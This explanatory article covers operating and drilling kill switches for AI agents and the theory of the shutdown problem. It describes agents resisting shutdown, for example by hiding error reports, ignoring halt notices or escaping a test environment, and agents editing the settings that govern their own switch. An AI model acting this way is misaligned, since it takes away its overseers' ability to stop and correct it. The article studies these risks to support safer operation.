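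Reliability engineers have a formula for parts that fail without anyone noticing, such as a fire sprinkler with a blocked pipe. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which the part fails, per month, and T the number of months between tests. The chance that the part has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the chance that the part doesn't work when someone needs it:

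```
average chance of failure on demand = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

λ = 0.1 a month, yearly test:   λT = 1.2   1 − 0.699/1.2 ≈ 0.42
λ = 0.1 a month, monthly test:  λT = 0.1   1 − 0.095/0.1 ≈ 0.05
```

A rate of 0.1 means the switch breaks about once every ten months on average. This rate is an assumption, and the right number depends on how often the shop changes its software. The last column below uses a rate one-fifth as high.

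| Time between tests | Chance of failure if λ = 0.1 | Chance of failure if λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 42% | 11% |
| Six months | 25% | 6% |
| One month | 5% | 1% |
| One week | 1% | 0.2% |

More frequent tests help at either rate, and they can help more than a second switch. If the shop had two independent switches with a λ of 0.1 and tested both on the same day each year, it would have about a 21% chance of finding both broken when it needed one. With a single such switch tested monthly, the chance of finding it broken would be 5%.

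The formula makes four assumptions, none of them quite true of software: failures come at a steady rate, the need for the switch arises at a random time, each test finds every fault, and staff repair those faults at once. Switches tend to break when programmers release a change, so a quick test after every release is more useful than one on a fixed date. Emergencies often follow releases too, so a switch may be needed just when it is most likely to be broken.

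The most doubtful assumption is that tests find every fault. Cloudflare had used its switch successfully many times without discovering the bug. Suppose monthly tests can find only 80% of faults. The other 20% would accumulate at 0.02 a month, so after three years the switch would have about a 51% chance of containing at least one fault that the tests can't find. Varying the tests is therefore as important as repeating them.

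### A drill, step by step

A test in a staging environment (a copy of the system that customers don't use) is easy to automate, and Datadog recommends one before anyone relies on a kill switch. But a copy can differ from the live system, for example by lacking the eighth server, and it shows nothing about how people respond. For that, the shop needs a drill on the live system:

1. Choose what to stop. It could be one tool, one customer segment or the whole agent. The choice should change from drill to drill and include things that nobody has stopped before.
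2. Put test tasks in progress. The shop can create 20 orders with cards that it owns, then have the agent start refunds on them. Some should be waiting for an order look-up when the stop comes, some should be at the payment company, and some should lack only the e-mail. One should involve a sub-agent and another a job scheduled for later. Every test order needs a label so that staff can find it afterwards.
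3. Start a fault without warning the team. An observer makes the test orders trigger refunds that they shouldn't get. Only the observer and one manager know about the drill, and either can call it off if a real emergency begins. The breaker should ignore the test orders this time, because the aim is to see how fast people react. A separate drill can test the breaker.
4. Time each stage of the response, from detecting the fault to the last unfinished action.
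5. Check the side effects where they arrive. The observer looks for refunds in the payment company's records and for e-mails in the test customers' inboxes. The flag's page only shows that somebody changed the flag.
6. Restore the service. Staff remove the test orders, deal with the half-finished tasks, turn the tool back on and check the first real refund.
7. Record the date, the software version, the times and every surprise, and give each fault to a named person to repair.

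The record of one drill could look like this:

```
10:00:00   test refunds begin, one a second
10:04:10   an alert reaches the employee on call
10:06:30   she identifies the refund agent
10:07:00   she turns the refund tool off, and the page shows "off"
10:07:25   the payment company accepts the last test refund
```

Real refunds of $80 each would have cost about $35,600 at this rate. The payment company accepted 25 of the refunds, worth $2,000 in total, after the page showed "off". The flag's delay is worth fixing, but the slow alert would have cost ten times as much.

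The employee in this example presumably knew what to do. In another drill, the person who normally operates the switch should be unreachable, so that somebody else on the rota has to find the instructions, log in and decide. Their success often depends on small details, such as whether their account has the right permission or whether the security code goes to the usual operator's phone.

A third kind of drill assumes that the vendor's console is down. The observer simulates the outage by forbidding the team to use the console, so the team has to stop the agent another way, for example by cancelling its key at the payment company. The shop should have a second key ready, or the drill will stop refunds for longer than planned. The shop also has to keep the written instructions somewhere other than the console.

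The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) already expects much of this from banks and large investment firms that trade by algorithm (PRA, 2018). A firm should periodically assess whether its kill switches work and how fast they are. Its written procedure should cover stopping and restarting, and name the people with authority to restart. A competent team that didn't write the code should do the testing, and the firm should document important differences between the test and live environments. The PRA doesn't say how often to test, so "periodically" could mean monthly or yearly, and the calculation above suggests that the difference is large.

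### How often do firms test?

There are few good figures on whether kill switches work when they are needed, even for trading firms. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they went out, but some had out-of-date policies, some hadn't clearly defined who owned which control, and some tested their algorithms without formal written procedures. The review doesn't mention kill switches. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the FCA said it had required formal attestations of progress from two firms and had made no further data requests since the review (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

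Among surveyed organisations that had AI in production, 23% had never tested whether they could terminate an agent, according to Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026). This is the most direct figure for AI agents. It comes from the full report on a survey of 459 professionals in the second quarter of 2026, nearly all of whom worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

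Not all of the other 77% can have tested a kill switch. About 294 of the organisations had AI in production, and 77% of them is about 226. Even by Kiteworks' higher figure, only 30% of all 459 organisations, or about 138, had a kill switch. At least 88 of the 226 must therefore have meant something else, such as ending a session by hand, or given another answer.

The share of organisations that have a kill switch is also uncertain. Kiteworks puts it at 30% in some places and 21% in others. It defines the 30% as having a formal, documented capability and describes the 21% as having an automated one, which might explain the gap, but it compares both figures with the same earlier forecast. ITPro reported that the remaining 79% lack a *tested* capability, but according to Kiteworks' own report they have no such capability at all.

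Kiteworks also claims that the gap has widened since its previous survey, in which 60% of 225 security, IT and risk leaders couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, according to *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings*. The two surveys had different samples and perhaps different questions, so the change may not be real. The earlier survey's comparison between controls seems more useful. *Data Security and Compliance Risk* reports that 58% monitored their AI and 59% had people review its actions, but only 40% had a kill switch, so many companies could apparently watch an agent misbehave but not stop it.

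Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. Respondents reported on their own organisations, and Kiteworks says it used AI to analyse the data and help write the report. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, though it is plausible that many companies have never tried to stop their agents.

Some companies first test a stop during a real incident. In the 2026 survey, 35% of North American organisations and 50% of those in the Middle East and Africa had tested during a real incident whether they could cut off an outside company's access. The Middle East and Africa figure comes from only 54 respondents.

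### Are live drills worth the disruption?

Live drills interrupt a working service and can break it. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend with invented data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. At Cloudflare, a drill that used the kill switch on an "execute" rule would have found the bug, but running it on the whole network at once would have caused the same outage.

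Both examples support running drills carefully rather than skipping them. Knight needed to check that the test data was gone before trading resumed, and it later added that step to its checklist. Cloudflare could have tried the switch on one server first. Operators can run an automated test in staging after every release, then try a live stop that affects only test customers, and stop a tool for real customers only after both have worked.

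Such a drill usually takes little staff time and delays few customers. If the retailer turns off refunds for five minutes, about ten customers have to wait for an employee, who spends 50 minutes on them in total. Twelve drills a year take ten hours of the employee's time, plus perhaps 100 hours of preparation.

The benefit depends on how often the retailer needs the switch. Suppose a runaway costs $24,000 if the switch works within five minutes, and $1,152,000 if it doesn't and the retailer has to wait four hours for its vendor:

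```
yearly test:    42% chance that the switch fails
monthly test:    5% chance that the switch fails
saving:         0.37 × ($1,152,000 − $24,000) ≈ $417,000 per runaway
```

Even if a runaway happened only once in ten years, monthly drills would save about $42,000 a year on average, far more than 110 hours of work is likely to cost. With a lower failure rate or a reliable breaker, the saving could be too small to justify monthly live drills, and quarterly ones might be enough.

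The objection to live drills is strongest for an agent that people depend on every minute, such as the one that blocks stolen cards. Its operator shouldn't turn it off for a drill unless a replacement is running. If the agent runs as several copies, the operator could stop one at a time, at a quiet hour, while the others handle the work. If there is only one copy and no replacement, a live drill and an emergency stop are both too risky, and the operator should build a replacement before relying on either.

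## Does a working kill switch solve the shutdown problem of AI theory?

A drill shows whether a stop reaches the agent and takes effect, but not what an agent would do if it could interfere with the stop, because the shop's refund agent has no way to try. Theorists study that case as the *shutdown problem*. An agent usually achieves less of its goal once it is off, so if it can influence its off switch, it has a reason to keep people from pressing it. A working kill switch leaves this reason in place but makes it harmless as long as the agent can't alter the switch or leave the systems that the switch controls.

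### Why an agent would interfere with its off switch

Suppose an agent's only goal is to close refund requests. It scores one point for each and expects to close 100 more today, unless staff turn it off first, which has a 30% chance of happening. By hiding an error report, the agent could lower that chance to 10%. By causing trouble, it could raise it to 50%. Its expected score depends on how many points the designers give it for being off:

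| What the agent does | 0 points for being off | 100 points for being off | 200 points for being off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone (30% chance of shutdown) | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| Hides the report (10%) | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Causes trouble (50%) | 50 | 100 | 150 |

If being off earns no points, the agent gains 20 points by hiding the report, so it would hide it even if that meant closing up to 20 fewer requests. If being off earns 200 points, the agent does best by provoking the staff into switching it off. It gains nothing either way only when being off earns exactly 100 points, and if it later expects to close 150 requests, it again gains by hiding the report. A program that picks the option with the highest expected score will behave this way without a fear of death or an instinct for survival.

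Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a general version of both results. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and keeps itself correctable as it changes or creates other agents. The shutdown problem is their small test case for this. They wanted a scoring rule under which an agent:

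1. shuts down when somebody presses the button;
2. doesn't try to prevent the press;
3. doesn't try to cause it;
4. builds only sub-agents that also obey shutdown orders;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The third requirement matters because an agent that wants to be off and can't press the button itself might do harm so that people press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that this danger isn't so serious, and proposes building agents that aim for their own shutdown. If such an agent worked out how to escape control, it would turn itself off instead of harming people.

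An obvious repair is to adjust the points continually, so that the agent always expects exactly as many from being shut down as from carrying on. Soares and colleagues found two faults in this method, called utility indifference. First, the agent won't make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that its sub-agents obey a shutdown order, because the adjustment makes up for whatever goes wrong after the shutdown button is pressed. If it is writing software for heavy machinery and a stop function would take an extra minute to add, it leaves the function out.

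The second fault is that the adjusted rule can give the agent a reason to shut itself down. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Under the adjusted rule, the agent values each plan by its average result in the cases where the button isn't pressed. With the arm, those are the cases where the coin lands heads, so the plan appears to be worth 10 points and the agent builds the arm, which shuts it down half the time.

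Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for less. He wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some "innocuous-seeming conditions" will often manipulate the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent's preferences are consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Another is that the agent cares only about what happens after any tampering, not about whether it tampered. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. In the refund example, an agent that counts only today's requests would give up at most 20 of them to hide the report. If a shutdown were permanent and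 the agent counted a year of such days, it would give up as many as 7,300.

The theorems are less alarming if the agent cares what people want. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that such an agent should take an urgent order to stop as evidence that continuing may do serious harm, and may then prefer to be shut down. It may also object to disobeying people, in which case it no longer meets Thornley's condition about tampering. The theorems therefore don't show that it's hard to build an agent that stops when people warn it of a catastrophe. To show that, one would also have to show that agents will be badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them.

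### The off-switch game

Researchers can calculate how much an agent should defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to benefit a human but isn't sure whether a planned action would. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

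Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is, but makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one:

```
act at once:               0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10              =  2
switch itself off:                                             0
defer, human never errs:   0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0               =  6
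defer, human errs at e:    0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10      =  6 − 10e

deferring beats acting while 6 − 10e > 2, so while e < 0.4
```

Deferring to a perfect human is worth more because she stops the bad action and allows the good one. The limit of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts at once. The same holds for any action worth +10 or −10 that the robot thinks is more likely good than bad: it should defer as long as the human errs less often than it would. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, she has to be wrong less than 5% of the time. If it is completely sure, only a perfect human is worth waiting for. (In the paper's own model of a fallible human, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.)

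The robot's uncertainty is therefore essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a related model, where an agent facing a fallible human will disable its switch unless it is uncertain. The robot also has to treat the human's decision as evidence about what she wants. If shutdowns happened at random, it would learn nothing from them and would have no reason to wait.

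Designers can't solve the shutdown problem just by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent more uncertain than its information warrants defers more readily but produces less value, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also say that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Sometimes a machine should overrule the person, as when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler wants to switch it off.

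Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. The agent may be uncertain only within a formula that its designers got wrong, so a human's protest would count as evidence only about the questions they left open. Suppose the designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve. It might study whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and then resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people.

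In the game, deferring means waiting for permission, so it is closer to an agent's approval setting than to an emergency stop. Deferring is useful only if somebody reads the robot's requests. A supervisor who approves everything gives an expected value of 2, the same as having no supervisor. One who catches half of the bad actions and approves all the good ones raises it to 4.

### Learning from being stopped

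Training can also bias an agent against shutdown, even if the agent never reasons about the switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Because of these interruptions, a trip outside yields an average reward of only 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though the designers set the rewards correctly.

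A *safely interruptible* agent eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary, externally imposed change in the agent's own behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings, such as rain. Whether the agent then becomes safely interruptible depends on its learning method.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" compares two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate how good an action is by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the next situation. Q-learning values that situation by the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes. Suppose the best action is worth 1, but a person forces the robot to do something worth 0. Q-learning still uses 1, but Sarsa uses 0, so a robot trained with Sarsa gradually learns to avoid places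 where people interrupt it. A small change fixes this: after an interruption, Sarsa should use the action that the robot would have chosen itself.

The proofs require the robot to keep exploring, which constant interruptions could prevent. A press of the button therefore takes effect only with some probability, which rises towards 100% as training continues. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but no business would install a refund switch that sometimes failed to work.

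It's also unclear whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. Orseau and Armstrong leave the question open for policy-search methods, a family that includes methods commonly used to train language models. The shop's agent probably doesn't learn while it works, but its vendor might train the next version on records of past tasks. If the vendor scores every task that staff interrupted as a failure, the new version may learn to avoid whatever tends to make staff step in, which could include reporting its own mistakes. Leaving those tasks out of the training data is likely to introduce a bias too.

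### Agents with no preference about how long they run

A more recent proposal aims to remove an agent's motive to resist shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would rather close ten refund requests in an hour than eight in an hour, but it has no preference between ten in an hour and 100 in a day. He proves that, given some other conditions, this makes the agent "neutral", which in practice should mean that it is unwilling to give up anything to change when it is shut down.

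Researchers have tried this in simple games where an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game longer. The training reward encourages the agent to vary the length of its games and to collect as many coins as it can within each length. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible results on both. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports that such agents were also significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down, in situations unlike their training.

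Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents perform worse. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100:

```
ordinary agent, always plays the long game:    100 coins
neutral agent, plays each half the time:       (1 + 100) ÷ 2 = 50.5 coins
```

The researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't show this loss. It compares an agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose, so both agents get a perfect score. Thorstad notes that the researchers know about the problem. But there are often good reasons to prefer a longer run, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if the long game offers enough coins.

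The objection seems strongest for agents that can affect how long they run. An agent that looks after its own servers should repair a failing one so that it can finish its work, and a neutral agent might not. The refund agent has no control over its running time, so neutrality would do little harm to its work and bring the shop little benefit. Whether neutrality is worth this drawback in more capable agents depends on how likely they are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad finds the existing arguments about that incomplete.

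### What theorists and operators each take for granted

Theorists and operators start from opposite assumptions.

| | Shutdown theory | Running a kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Will the agent leave the switch alone? | Does the order arrive, cover every path and leave a safe state? |
| Usual assumption | The button works if the agent doesn't interfere | The agent can't alter the switch or leave the systems it governs |
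| Where the remedy goes | The agent's goals and training | Gateways, credentials, networks and staff procedures |
| A failure it leaves open | A willing agent whose stop order never arrives | An agent with administrator rights over the gateway |

Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. If the shop only revoked its credentials and nobody told it to stop, even a future agent with no objection to being turned off could go on paying refunds until its last token expired, and any script it had scheduled would still run. Conversely, even if a gateway passes every monthly drill, the drills don't show what the agent would do if it had permission to edit the gateway's rules.

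An "external" kill switch may or may not depend on the agent's compliance. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park distinguish internal kill switches, which change the agent itself through its training, standing instructions or the software that runs the model, from external ones, which act only through its surroundings, such as a web page or a tool's output. In the tests they designed, an external switch is a message that the agent reads, so it works only if the agent complies. The same is true of the halt notice that most agents ignored in Munirathinam's tests. A gateway that refuses a payment is also outside the agent, but it works whether or not the agent complies. An operator buying an "external kill switch" should therefore ask whether it depends on the agent's compliance.

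The two fields overlap in a few places. Soares and colleagues ask what "shut down" should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Dropping the controls of its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything it had started could keep parts of the agent running for days. Operators face the same problem of finding a safe state, and the theorists hadn't solved it either. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how an agent should prepare for an interruption it knows is coming, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, and think this may need a completely different solution. For ordinary business software, draining tasks before maintenance already handles much of this problem without the agent having to anticipate the interruption.

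### How long outside enforcement is enough

For most agents that companies run today, ordinary enforcement from outside the agent should be enough. Soares and colleagues, who take the shutdown problem seriously, say it is straightforward to make simple agents stop at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, manipulating the people who might press it or creating agents without buttons. The shop's agent has only three fixed tools, so it has little scope for any of this. If it can't reach the flag service and the gateway holds the only payment key, the gateway can block a refund regardless of the agent's goals.

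A company that rents a model also has little choice but to rely on enforcement. It can't inspect the model's goals or retrain it to be neutral about shutdown, but it can revoke its access keys. Enforcement also protects against problems unrelated to shutdown resistance, such as bugs, stolen credentials and badly written instructions.

The argument for worrying despite a working kill switch is that enforcement weakens as agents become more capable. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent smarter than people might get around limits that looked very solid to its makers, and they consider it unwise to build a system that would resist shutdown if it could. In their view, penalizing tampering doesn't help much because it gives the agent a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. In experiments since 2025, some models have acted against shutdown in some situations, though Thorstad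 considers the evidence far too limited to support claims about catastrophe.

But an agent can defeat a switch without trying to resist shutdown. A coding agent may remove a block simply because it looks like another fault to fix. In July 2026, OpenAI's research agents broke out of their test environment, which showed that capable agents can get past a boundary in the course of a task. So the shop has to know what an agent can access, though it can postpone the question of the agent's goals.

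| What the agent can do | What the switch then depends on |
|---|---|
| Call a few fixed tools through a gateway | The gateway and the network rules |
| Run code on a machine that also stores the switch's settings | File permissions that keep the agent away from those settings |
| Manage the cloud account that hosts the gateway | The agent's willingness to leave the gateway alone |
| Write the reports that staff use to decide on a stop | Records that the agent can't edit, or else its honesty |

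In the last two rows, the theoretical problem has become a practical one, even if the agent is no smarter than the one answering customers. The operator can usually return to an earlier row by splitting the work between two identities, so that the agent managing the cloud account can't touch the gateway or the logs. That gets harder as companies ask agents to manage more of their systems, including the security systems. At some point the safeguard depends partly on the agent's own disposition, and the operator has to rely on the developer's training and whatever evidence the developer can offer that it worked.

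An agent can move down the table without anyone deciding that it should. For example, the refund agent might get a new tool for updating the shop's opening hours. If the opening hours and the `refunds_enabled` flag are in the same settings file, and the tool can write to the whole file, the agent can now turn its own refunds back on.
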